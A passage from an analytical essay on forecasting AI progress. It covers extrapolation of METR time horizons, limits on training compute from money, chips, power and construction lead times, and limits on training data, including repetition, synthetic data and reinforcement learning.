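**horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)**

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. When both parts follow logistic curves, the base curve's inflection point is 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also tried other shapes for the two parts and compared all the curves by mean squared error, whose square root gives the typical size of an error.

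| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, both splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fair. They tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and most of their curves have more adjustable constants than METR's. The single sigmoid also minimises errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises proportional errors. Measured in minutes, a 10% miss on a system with a time horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the sum of squares, while a 100% miss on GPT-4 adds only 16. The last few systems therefore determine where the sigmoid bends, and they span little more than a year.

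Later measurements provide a better test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used, so the fitted plateau cannot be much above four and a half hours. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published by The Decoder, reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, before the preprint appeared but just after its data end. On METR's current tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours, which raises the plateau to about six. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is twice that plateau, and Claude Mythos Preview's is longer still. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches down to 5 hours, so that measurement alone would not rule out the plateau, but with Claude Mythos Preview above it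 as well, the single sigmoid is no longer tenable. The fit failed in the way Sandberg and colleagues describe, by placing the inflection point near the present and the ceiling not far above the current level.

The two-part model has not had such a test, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that, and METR has published no time horizon since May. Both curves were probably too low even before July. Starting from three hours for GPT-5 and doubling every seven months gives a time horizon of about nine hours in July 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had passed that level by May.

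The new readings also don't affect the more general idea behind the two-part model. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several technologies, each following its own logistic curve, with inflection points evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then falls each time a technology levels off, and growth ends after the last one. With four technologies, each drop is about a quarter of the original growth rate. Growth stays exponential only if developers find new technologies as fast as the old ones level off. The trend since 2019 may well be a succession of this kind, in which reasoning took over from larger models and more data. In that case, the date of a plateau depends on when the next breakthrough comes, a question Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

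*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown from a specific cause rather than from the shape of a curve. It attributes the recent pace to developers' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this spending is a sizeable share of all compute spending, it can no longer grow faster than the total, so the essay predicts that time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its median forecast for AGI is still only three years away. People can check a forecast like this against spending before the slowdown shows in any benchmark.

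### The argument that the trend must steepen

Some forecasters expect growth to accelerate rather than plateau. If AI systems acquire the skills that leave people with no obvious limit to their time horizon, the doubling time must shorten along the way, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months.

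The conclusion follows from the premise, but sceptics doubt the premise that developers will build a system with all those skills by the present route. Past data are as little help here as they are with ceilings. In the example, the second doubling takes 12 days less than the first, which is about as hard to detect as the damping at 10% of a ceiling. When METR compared curves on systems released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a finite date. That is evidence against steepening in those years, but only weak evidence about later ones.

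More recent evidence points towards faster growth. In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's own index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. A commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), grants that one could argue from the public models alone that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at an unchanged rate, but it considers that argument untenable once the internal models are included.

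The growth rate has roughly doubled, but if it stays at the new level, the trend is again exponential, only steeper. To show continuous steepening, METR would need at least three successive periods, each with faster growth than the last. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with competitors.

Extrapolation has sometimes underestimated progress. One example uses a different measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). From data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this measure could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes already, although the model had nearly exhausted their tasks too.

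AI systems perform much worse on real work than their benchmark results suggest. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay every milestone by the time the horizon takes to double about five times. Naam also reports slower growth on real work, which is a more serious problem because a forecast based on the benchmark growth rate would be further off each year.

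### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Every forecast of this kind treats each doubling of the time horizon as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, and compared this with the time people need. For most task lengths, each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty, as METR's method assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes the difficulty hardly changes. Advancing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than advancing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

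When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fit, their curve scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their direct estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, nearly match METR's time horizons, so METR's chart still tracks ability even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

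The larger problem is that METR does not yet have tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. Suppose that ability keeps growing steadily, but that above 16 hours each doubling of task length adds twice as much difficulty as before. The doubling time then goes from four months to eight, and the chart bends as if nearing a ceiling, although AI progress has not slowed. If difficulty instead levels off for tasks of a week or a month, the time horizon will rise sharply even though AI is not improving any faster. Forecasters would need to check a bend in either direction against another measure of ability before using it to change a forecast.

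### How much a ceiling changes the date

Take a time horizon of 16 hours that would double every four months without a ceiling, and a target of 2,000 hours, or one working year. On a logistic curve, the wait is

**years = (1/k) × [ln(2,000/16) + ln((L − 16)/(L − 2,000))]**

with k = 2.08 a year, which corresponds to a four-month doubling. The first logarithm gives the wait without a ceiling, and the second gives the delay that the ceiling adds.

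| Ceiling (hours) | Horizon after 15 months | Horizon after 2 years | Years until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 1,024 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 213 | 975 | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 205 | 818 | 2.7 |
| 2,100 | 197 | 692 | 3.8 |
| 1,900 | 195 | 669 | Never |

Even a ceiling at only twice the target adds just four months. To delay the target by more than a year, the ceiling has to lie within about 15% of it, and there is no particular reason to expect such a coincidence. A fixed ceiling therefore mostly decides whether the milestone arrives, and seldom when. (Slower growth in the inputs is another matter, because it can cause long delays without any ceiling.)

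The middle columns show that signs of a ceiling would appear late. After 15 months, the time horizons under all five assumptions are within about 10% of each other, a spread far smaller than the error in METR's latest measurements. After two years, a careful observer could probably tell that a ceiling was near. But the time horizons in the last two rows would still differ by only 3%, even though the milestone arrives in one case and never arrives in the other.

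This result depends on the logistic form, in which growth slows late. On a Gompertz curve, the sigmoid used for the earlier table of ceilings on effective compute, growth slows from the beginning. If the present doubling time is again four months, a ceiling of 20,000 hours delays the target to 3.9 years, and a ceiling of 4,000 hours delays it to 5.5 years.

Past growth is evidence against a Gompertz curve, on which growth slows gradually. On such a curve with a ceiling of 20,000 hours, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would have doubled every seven weeks three years ago. METR's measurements from that period show a doubling time of about six months. A Gompertz curve could still be right only if something else, such as the arrival of reasoning models, sped growth up enough to hide the slowdown. The record therefore makes gradual slowing less likely, but it is not evidence against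 a ceiling that takes effect late. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a late ceiling below 2,000 hours should lower by 20% the probability that the milestone ever arrives by this route, and barely change the dates in the other 80% of cases.

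## Estimating the limits on computing power

To estimate the limits on computing power, a forecaster can count the dollars, chips and power stations behind a training run. The size of the run is a product of four factors:

**training compute = chip budget × peak FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, often around 40%. Epoch AI found that it is rising only slightly, so growth has to come mainly from the other three factors. To bound the total, the forecaster estimates how far each factor can grow by a given year and what would stop its growth.

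*AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, examines whether training compute can keep growing at its recent rate until 2030. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If this continues, the largest training run of 2030 will use 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025. Epoch AI looked at investment, chip production, power, data, and communication delays inside large clusters, and found nothing that clearly rules out such a run. Human-written text may run out, but other sources of data could replace it. Epoch AI thinks the growth would most likely end early because of a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power.

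This result is weaker than it may seem. If five independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of ending the trend before 2030, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would end it.

### Money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, which is almost 1% of gross world product, or 3% of US GDP. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

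Most of this money used to come from the profits of a few large technology companies. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and be almost twice as large two years later. Outside investors would have to supply the difference, and they have begun to do so. By June 2026 the five companies had raised $255 billion from investors, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

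Cash flow is therefore not a hard limit, and AI laboratories can borrow too. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's expansion was financed. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors asked for 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and will be repaid last. Another $15.2 billion went into five data centres, with Google guaranteeing the rent. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the expansion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

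If demand for AI disappointed, the suppliers would lose sales just when they had to pay out on their guarantees. Anthropic's revenue passed $47 billion a year in May 2026 and OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February, but together these equal less than a tenth of the industry's capital spending. Even if their combined revenue tripled every year, it would not match the present level of that spending until late 2028.

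If spending grows 70% a year, it will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $4.9 trillion in 2029 (15% of present US GDP) and $8.4 trillion in 2030 (25%). The Apollo programme cost 2.2% of GDP a year. Unless AI speeds up the whole economy, spending growth has to slow before 2030, and probably by 2029.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Chip production limits how much computing power money can buy. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

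The leading laboratories have been growing faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. They can outpace the industry because together they used only about 15 to 20% of its output at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

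Memory may run short before processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as becoming a binding constraint. Its dominant producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, also make about 70% of the world's ordinary memory chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that high-bandwidth memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A shortage raises prices, so each dollar buys fewer operations, even if it doesn't stop anyone from building. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, after many years of computing getting cheaper.

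Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, but it takes time to supply. The largest training runs' power draw has grown 2.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, an output that only the largest power plants can match. Epoch AI acknowledges that supplying a run with more than a few gigawatts may be impossible by then. Developers can partly get around this by spreading a run over several sites, or by installing their own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries.

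So far the sites have kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, for a while the largest, has about 1.1 gigawatts. Growing from that size to 10 gigawatts would take under three years at that rate. A 10-gigawatt site would cost about $380 billion up front, at $38 billion per gigawatt, so power and money would become problems at about the same time.

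### Construction time

Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* originally made this argument, and defines lead time as the period between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Its estimates of lead time depend on what a laboratory has to build or buy.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
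|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to check the returns from each expansion before paying for the next, rather than pay for everything at once, so longer lead times mean slower growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If the trend continued, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's projection, which adjusts for lead times, reaches that level around 2035.

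We can reproduce the five-year delay with a simple model in which the growth rate is inversely proportional to the lead time. If the lead time starts at one year and grows by a year with each factor of ten, the wait for the trillion-dollar stock rises from 5.3 years to 10.2. But the table lists a lead time of at least two years for projects of OpenAI's present size, and if we start from two years, the wait is only 7.8 years. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each factor of ten adds just four months, which, from a one-year start, makes the wait just under 7 years. A delay of two years is therefore about as easy to defend as a delay of five.

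Lead times also vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four or five years. Investors do not always wait for results either, since the lenders behind Anthropic's expansion committed much of their money before its revenue rose sharply. OpenAI's spending on compute has since grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. This growth is only weak evidence against the argument, because a laboratory can expand by renting existing data centres, which does not add to the world's total stock. Anthropic, for example, rented the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI.

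### The length of a training run

Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute.

This cannot go on, because a developer who starts too early misses the improvements that arrive during the run. Suppose that the resources available for a run, including better algorithms, grow by a factor of G each year, and that the run uses only what existed on its first day. If it has to finish by a fixed date and lasts T years, its effective compute is proportional to T × G⁻ᵀ. This is largest when

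**T = 1 / ln G**

With the growth rates used earlier for hardware, investment and algorithms, G is 11.25 and the best length for a training run is five months. If investment stops growing, G falls to 4.5 and the best length rises to eight months. The formula ignores the drawback of waiting longer for a product, which is a reason to prefer shorter runs.

Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months wasteful. It expects runs to reach that length around 2027 if they keep getting longer at the past rate, and they would reach a full year around 2029. But runs may already have stopped getting longer, since frontier runs are settling at about two months, according to recent reports. Once they stop, growth in training compute falls from 4.8-fold a year to about 3.2-fold unless developers add chips faster.

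Developers have some room to increase training compute faster than the supply of chips grows, because a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of the world's AI chips. If installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, training compute grows 4.8-fold a year, and runs don't get longer, a single run will need a quarter of the world's AI chips after three years and all of them after five. Customers would presumably object well before that, since they use the same chips.

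### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

The individual limits suggest that computing power will grow rapidly, then much more slowly once spending levels off. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates both rates. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and the system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. That is about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. Computing power per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth came from the cost of the largest training system, which rose about 2.35-fold a year.

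Abilene would cost about $25 billion. On the same trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If funding stops growing after 2028, computing power can grow only through better price-performance. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

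Readers of the essay objected that chip designers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing the margins would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader estimated from the supply side that if chip production expands 1.3-fold a year and the chips improve 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the second factor of 2,000 takes about 17 years. The estimated time is sensitive to small differences in the annual growth rate, but growth would still be slower than before under either objection.

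The funding assumption has held up better in 2026 than Nesov expected. At $38 billion a gigawatt, his $140 billion system corresponds to 3.7 gigawatts. OpenAI forecast that it would have more than 10 gigawatts across all its sites in 2027, so a 3.7-gigawatt system in 2028 now looks likely. The $770 billion system corresponds to 20 gigawatts. Broadcom and its financial partners describe their deal with Anthropic as the first in a programme to equip several laboratories with more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

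But these totals cover many data centres, and companies use most of them to serve customers. If the largest training system took a quarter of one year's capital spending, a $770 billion system would need an industry that spends about $3 trillion a year, or 9% of US GDP. Spending would reach that level around the start of 2029 if it grew by 70% a year and investors stayed willing to fund it. The evidence so far justifies delaying the predicted slowdown by a year or two, but not removing it. That delay matters a good deal, because one more year of 3.55-fold growth is equivalent to almost four years of 1.4-fold growth.

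### A bound for 2030

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of publicly known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying this figure by five years of growth in each factor gives a rough bound for 2030. The table assumes a starting budget of $10 billion, about the cost of the hardware in the second phase of Colossus, and that the Grok 4 run took three months.

| Growth from 2025 to 2030 | Low | Central | High |
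|---|---|---|---|
| Chip budget | 5 ($50 billion) | 25 ($250 billion) | 72 ($720 billion) |
| Peak FLOP per second per dollar | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Length of the run | 1 (3 months) | 2 (6 months) | 4 (1 year) |
| All three together | 12.5 | 185 | 2,200 |
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |

The central budget grows 1.9-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of the largest clusters has grown, and the high budget grows 2.35-fold a year, Nesov's rate. The three rates of improvement in price-performance are 1.2-fold, 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold a year. The central result is close to the 10²⁹ FLOP given in *AI in 2030*.

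Spending contributes 62% of the central growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and slightly more than half of the gap between the low and high columns. Refining the budget row would therefore improve the estimate most. The rows are also linked, because if investors spend less, the best length for a training run increases, which offsets a little of the loss.

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the central projection for a training run in 2030 is equivalent to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, the low projection to 10³¹ and the high projection to 2 × 10³³. Epoch AI's old central estimate of the compute required for transformative AI, 10³² FLOP, falls within this range. On that estimate, investors' decisions over the next few years could determine whether transformative AI arrives before the slowdown or long after it.

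### A limit forecast in 2022

Forecasters have predicted the end of compute growth before. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended this trend and estimated the cost at the rates Google charged for its chips. On this projection, the largest model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the number of operations per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US GDP by May 2027.

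They then made a separate estimate from the supply of chips. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would occupy every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, that would delay that point by only one year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so. They expected later progress to rely more on better algorithms, better hardware and specialised applications.

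The 3.4-month doubling trend did break. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of about six months in 2022, and growth has stayed near that rate. Had the 3.4-month trend continued, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4. Lohn and Musser were also nearly right about GPT-4. They estimated that it would take at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it had 100 times the parameters of GPT-3, and Nesov estimates that it actually took about 2 × 10²⁵.

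Yet the paper would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of AI progress. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3 five years earlier. Progress in capabilities did not slow either. Time horizons have grown more than 200-fold since GPT-4, and general models trained with record amounts of compute led this growth.

Part of the problem was the growth rate. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, and any cost that grows that fast soon reaches the size of GDP. That limit is real, but the cost of training has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from $300 million in 2025, it would not reach present US GDP until about 2038.

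Developers also pushed back one of the limits. Lohn and Musser called moving data between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work across many more chips. The largest system Lohn and Musser described used 4,480 chips, but by 2024 developers were training on about 100,000. Limits that depend on engineering should have wider error bars than limits that depend on the size of the economy, because many well-paid people are trying to overcome the engineering limits.

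### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum for the energy an operation takes. According to Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the H100 would be using more than 200,000 times the minimum.

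Practical chips will become hard to improve much sooner. A 2023 theoretical analysis by Ho and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, suggests that hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. At 1.3-fold a year, a 50-fold improvement would take 15 years, until about 2040. Progress could slow earlier, as it did when smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power. If only a 50-fold improvement remained, Nesov's slow phase would stop around 2040, far short of its second factor of 2,000.

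Physical limits hardly matter for a training run in 2030, because money will run out long before they are reached. The world uses about 23,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 8 × 10¹⁹ joules. If all of it powered H100 chips running at peak speed, with none used for cooling, they could perform about 10³² FLOP. Chips 50 times as efficient could perform 6 × 10³³. These totals are roughly 1,000 and 60,000 times the 10²⁹ FLOP projected for 2030.

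Cotra's higher anchors would be much harder to reach. Even after the largest gain she allowed from better algorithms, her long-horizon median is 10³⁴ FLOP, which would take nearly two years of the world's electricity on the improved chips. The evolution anchor is 10³⁶ FLOP, which would take about 170 years of it. A 50-fold improvement also covers less than two of the six orders of magnitude by which she let hardware prices fall. Cheaper manufacturing could lower the price further, but it would not reduce the electricity needed. Anyone who uses the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the date therefore has to assume a different kind of hardware, far more electricity, or larger gains from algorithms than Cotra allowed.

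## Estimating the limits on training data

A training run of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the central projection for 2030, is only worth its cost if there is enough for the model to learn from. A language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token it reads, so

**C = 6 × N × D**

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer with more compute could spend all of it on a larger model, but does better by increasing N and D together. On the standard estimate, the best balance for an ordinary model is about 20 tokens per parameter. If k is that ratio, N equals D/k, and the largest run that a given amount of text can support at the best balance is

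**C = (6/k) × D²**

With k = 20 and D = 400 trillion tokens, training compute C is 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The central run for 2030 would need about 550 trillion tokens. Because D is squared, a tenfold error in the amount of text becomes a hundredfold error in compute.

### How much text there is

The figure of 400 trillion comes from work at Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens.

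They then made two adjustments. They judged that between 10% and 40% of the web's text was good enough to train on after duplicates were removed. Because models can train on the same text several times, they also treated the usable text as equivalent to three to five times as much. Taking 20% and a factor of four gives about 400 trillion tokens. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which corresponds to training runs of between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

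Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Combining that trend with a projection of compute, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock of text by 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers would run out sooner if they kept training small models on more text than makes the best use of training compute, a practice that makes the models cheaper to run.

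Less than two years before, most of the same researchers had given a much earlier date. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024, and both of its 90% intervals ended in 2025. The researchers had assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from books, scientific papers and similar sources, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Experiments published in 2023 showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that repeating data during training did little harm at first, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

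The estimate of usable text rose about 30-fold because researchers learned to use more of the web, which had itself hardly changed. That much more text supports a training run 900 times as large. Yet the projected date when text runs out moved only four years later, because demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year and so increases 30-fold in 3.9 years. The amount of usable text is therefore very uncertain, and the date it runs out somewhat less so. The old intervals for that date were still too narrow, since the new median falls more than two years after they end.

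Revisions can also go the other way. Many developers now train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that these need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter, and suggests that 240 might be the best ratio for a very sparse one. With k = 240, the same 400 trillion tokens support a run of only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. (Sparse models also learn more per operation, so the loss in capability is smaller than the loss in compute.)

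### Repeating the same text

Repetition is already part of the 400 trillion, so a forecaster should not add it again. The question is whether the factor of three to five was right. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models that saw only fresh text. A token read for the second time was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after a number of passes that depends on the tokens per parameter:

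**passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24**

At 20 tokens per parameter, this is 5.5 passes through the text. The first pass counts in full and the other 4.5 count half, so the text is worth about 3.3 times its length, near the bottom of the assumed range. At about the same point, extra compute stopped helping, no matter how it was divided between model size and repetition.

Larger models tolerate less repetition of a given text. With a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to four for one of 2 billion. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain this with a penalty for overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the number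 of parameters, divided by the amount of unique text. In the older formula, extra repetition could only stop helping, not make the model worse.

But the penalty depends on how developers train. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping parameters small. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that an ordinary method that also repeats its text would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. If that held for the whole web, the largest useful training run would grow 27-fold.

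The estimate may not hold, because the experiments used about a 500,000th of the good text on the web and the estimate refers to a limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that small experiments can mislead, because the number of repeats changes as the training budget grows. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found further improvements, but also that the best settings can require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps, a problem that buying more chips does not solve.

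### Synthetic data and other media

AI systems can write as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, which is comparable to all the high-quality text in the largest public archive of the web. But repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models makes the text more uniform and less like human writing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human text. Synthetic text can therefore supplement human text but has not replaced it. Writing and checking it also takes compute, so a shortage of data partly becomes a need for more compute per useful token.

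Images and video are harder to assess. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, together roughly three times the unfiltered text of the indexed web, and thought this too little to prevent a bottleneck. A year later, Epoch AI suggested that other media might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Both figures depend on a convention for converting pictures into tokens (the earlier estimate counts one second of video as about 30), which doesn't measure how much a model learns about law or chemistry from that second. Private messages and closed social networks would add about a year and a half of growth, if the law and the companies that own them allowed their use.

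### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs far less human data when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or code with tests. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1 learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own, around 100,000 times as many.

This training gets around the limit on text if it creates new abilities, because developers can then keep improving models by adding compute after the text runs out. If it only draws out abilities that the model already acquired from text, the supply of text still limits what the model can do.

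Nesov's essay describes evidence for the second view. Researchers gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. More training did not increase the number of attempts the original models needed to catch up. Another team brought a model close to the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning by training it on only 1,000 worked solutions, which suggests that the ability was already there. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is also consistent with this view, since it found that repeating a small set of long worked solutions can be better than using more examples.

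However, the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from self-play alone, so reinforcement learning can create abilities in some settings. Nesov accepts that it might do so in language models with more compute. The test with many attempts also understates the value of reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 400 attempts, but it is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right. On long tasks, greater reliability amounts to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds more than a third of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise time horizons a long way without teaching the model anything new about any single step.

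The evidence since then favours the optimists, though not decisively. Forethought argues that the shortage of good internet text held AI back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. It also finds that what models learn this way still transfers poorly to other kinds of work. Automating AI research might then require practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, including judging which experiments are worth running, for which there is little data of any kind. An opinion article in IEEE Spectrum likewise argues that the bottleneck is building realistic practice environments. Counting the tokens on the web doesn't measure this shortage of practice tasks, which is worst for the work that is hardest to assess.

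### What to enter in the forecast

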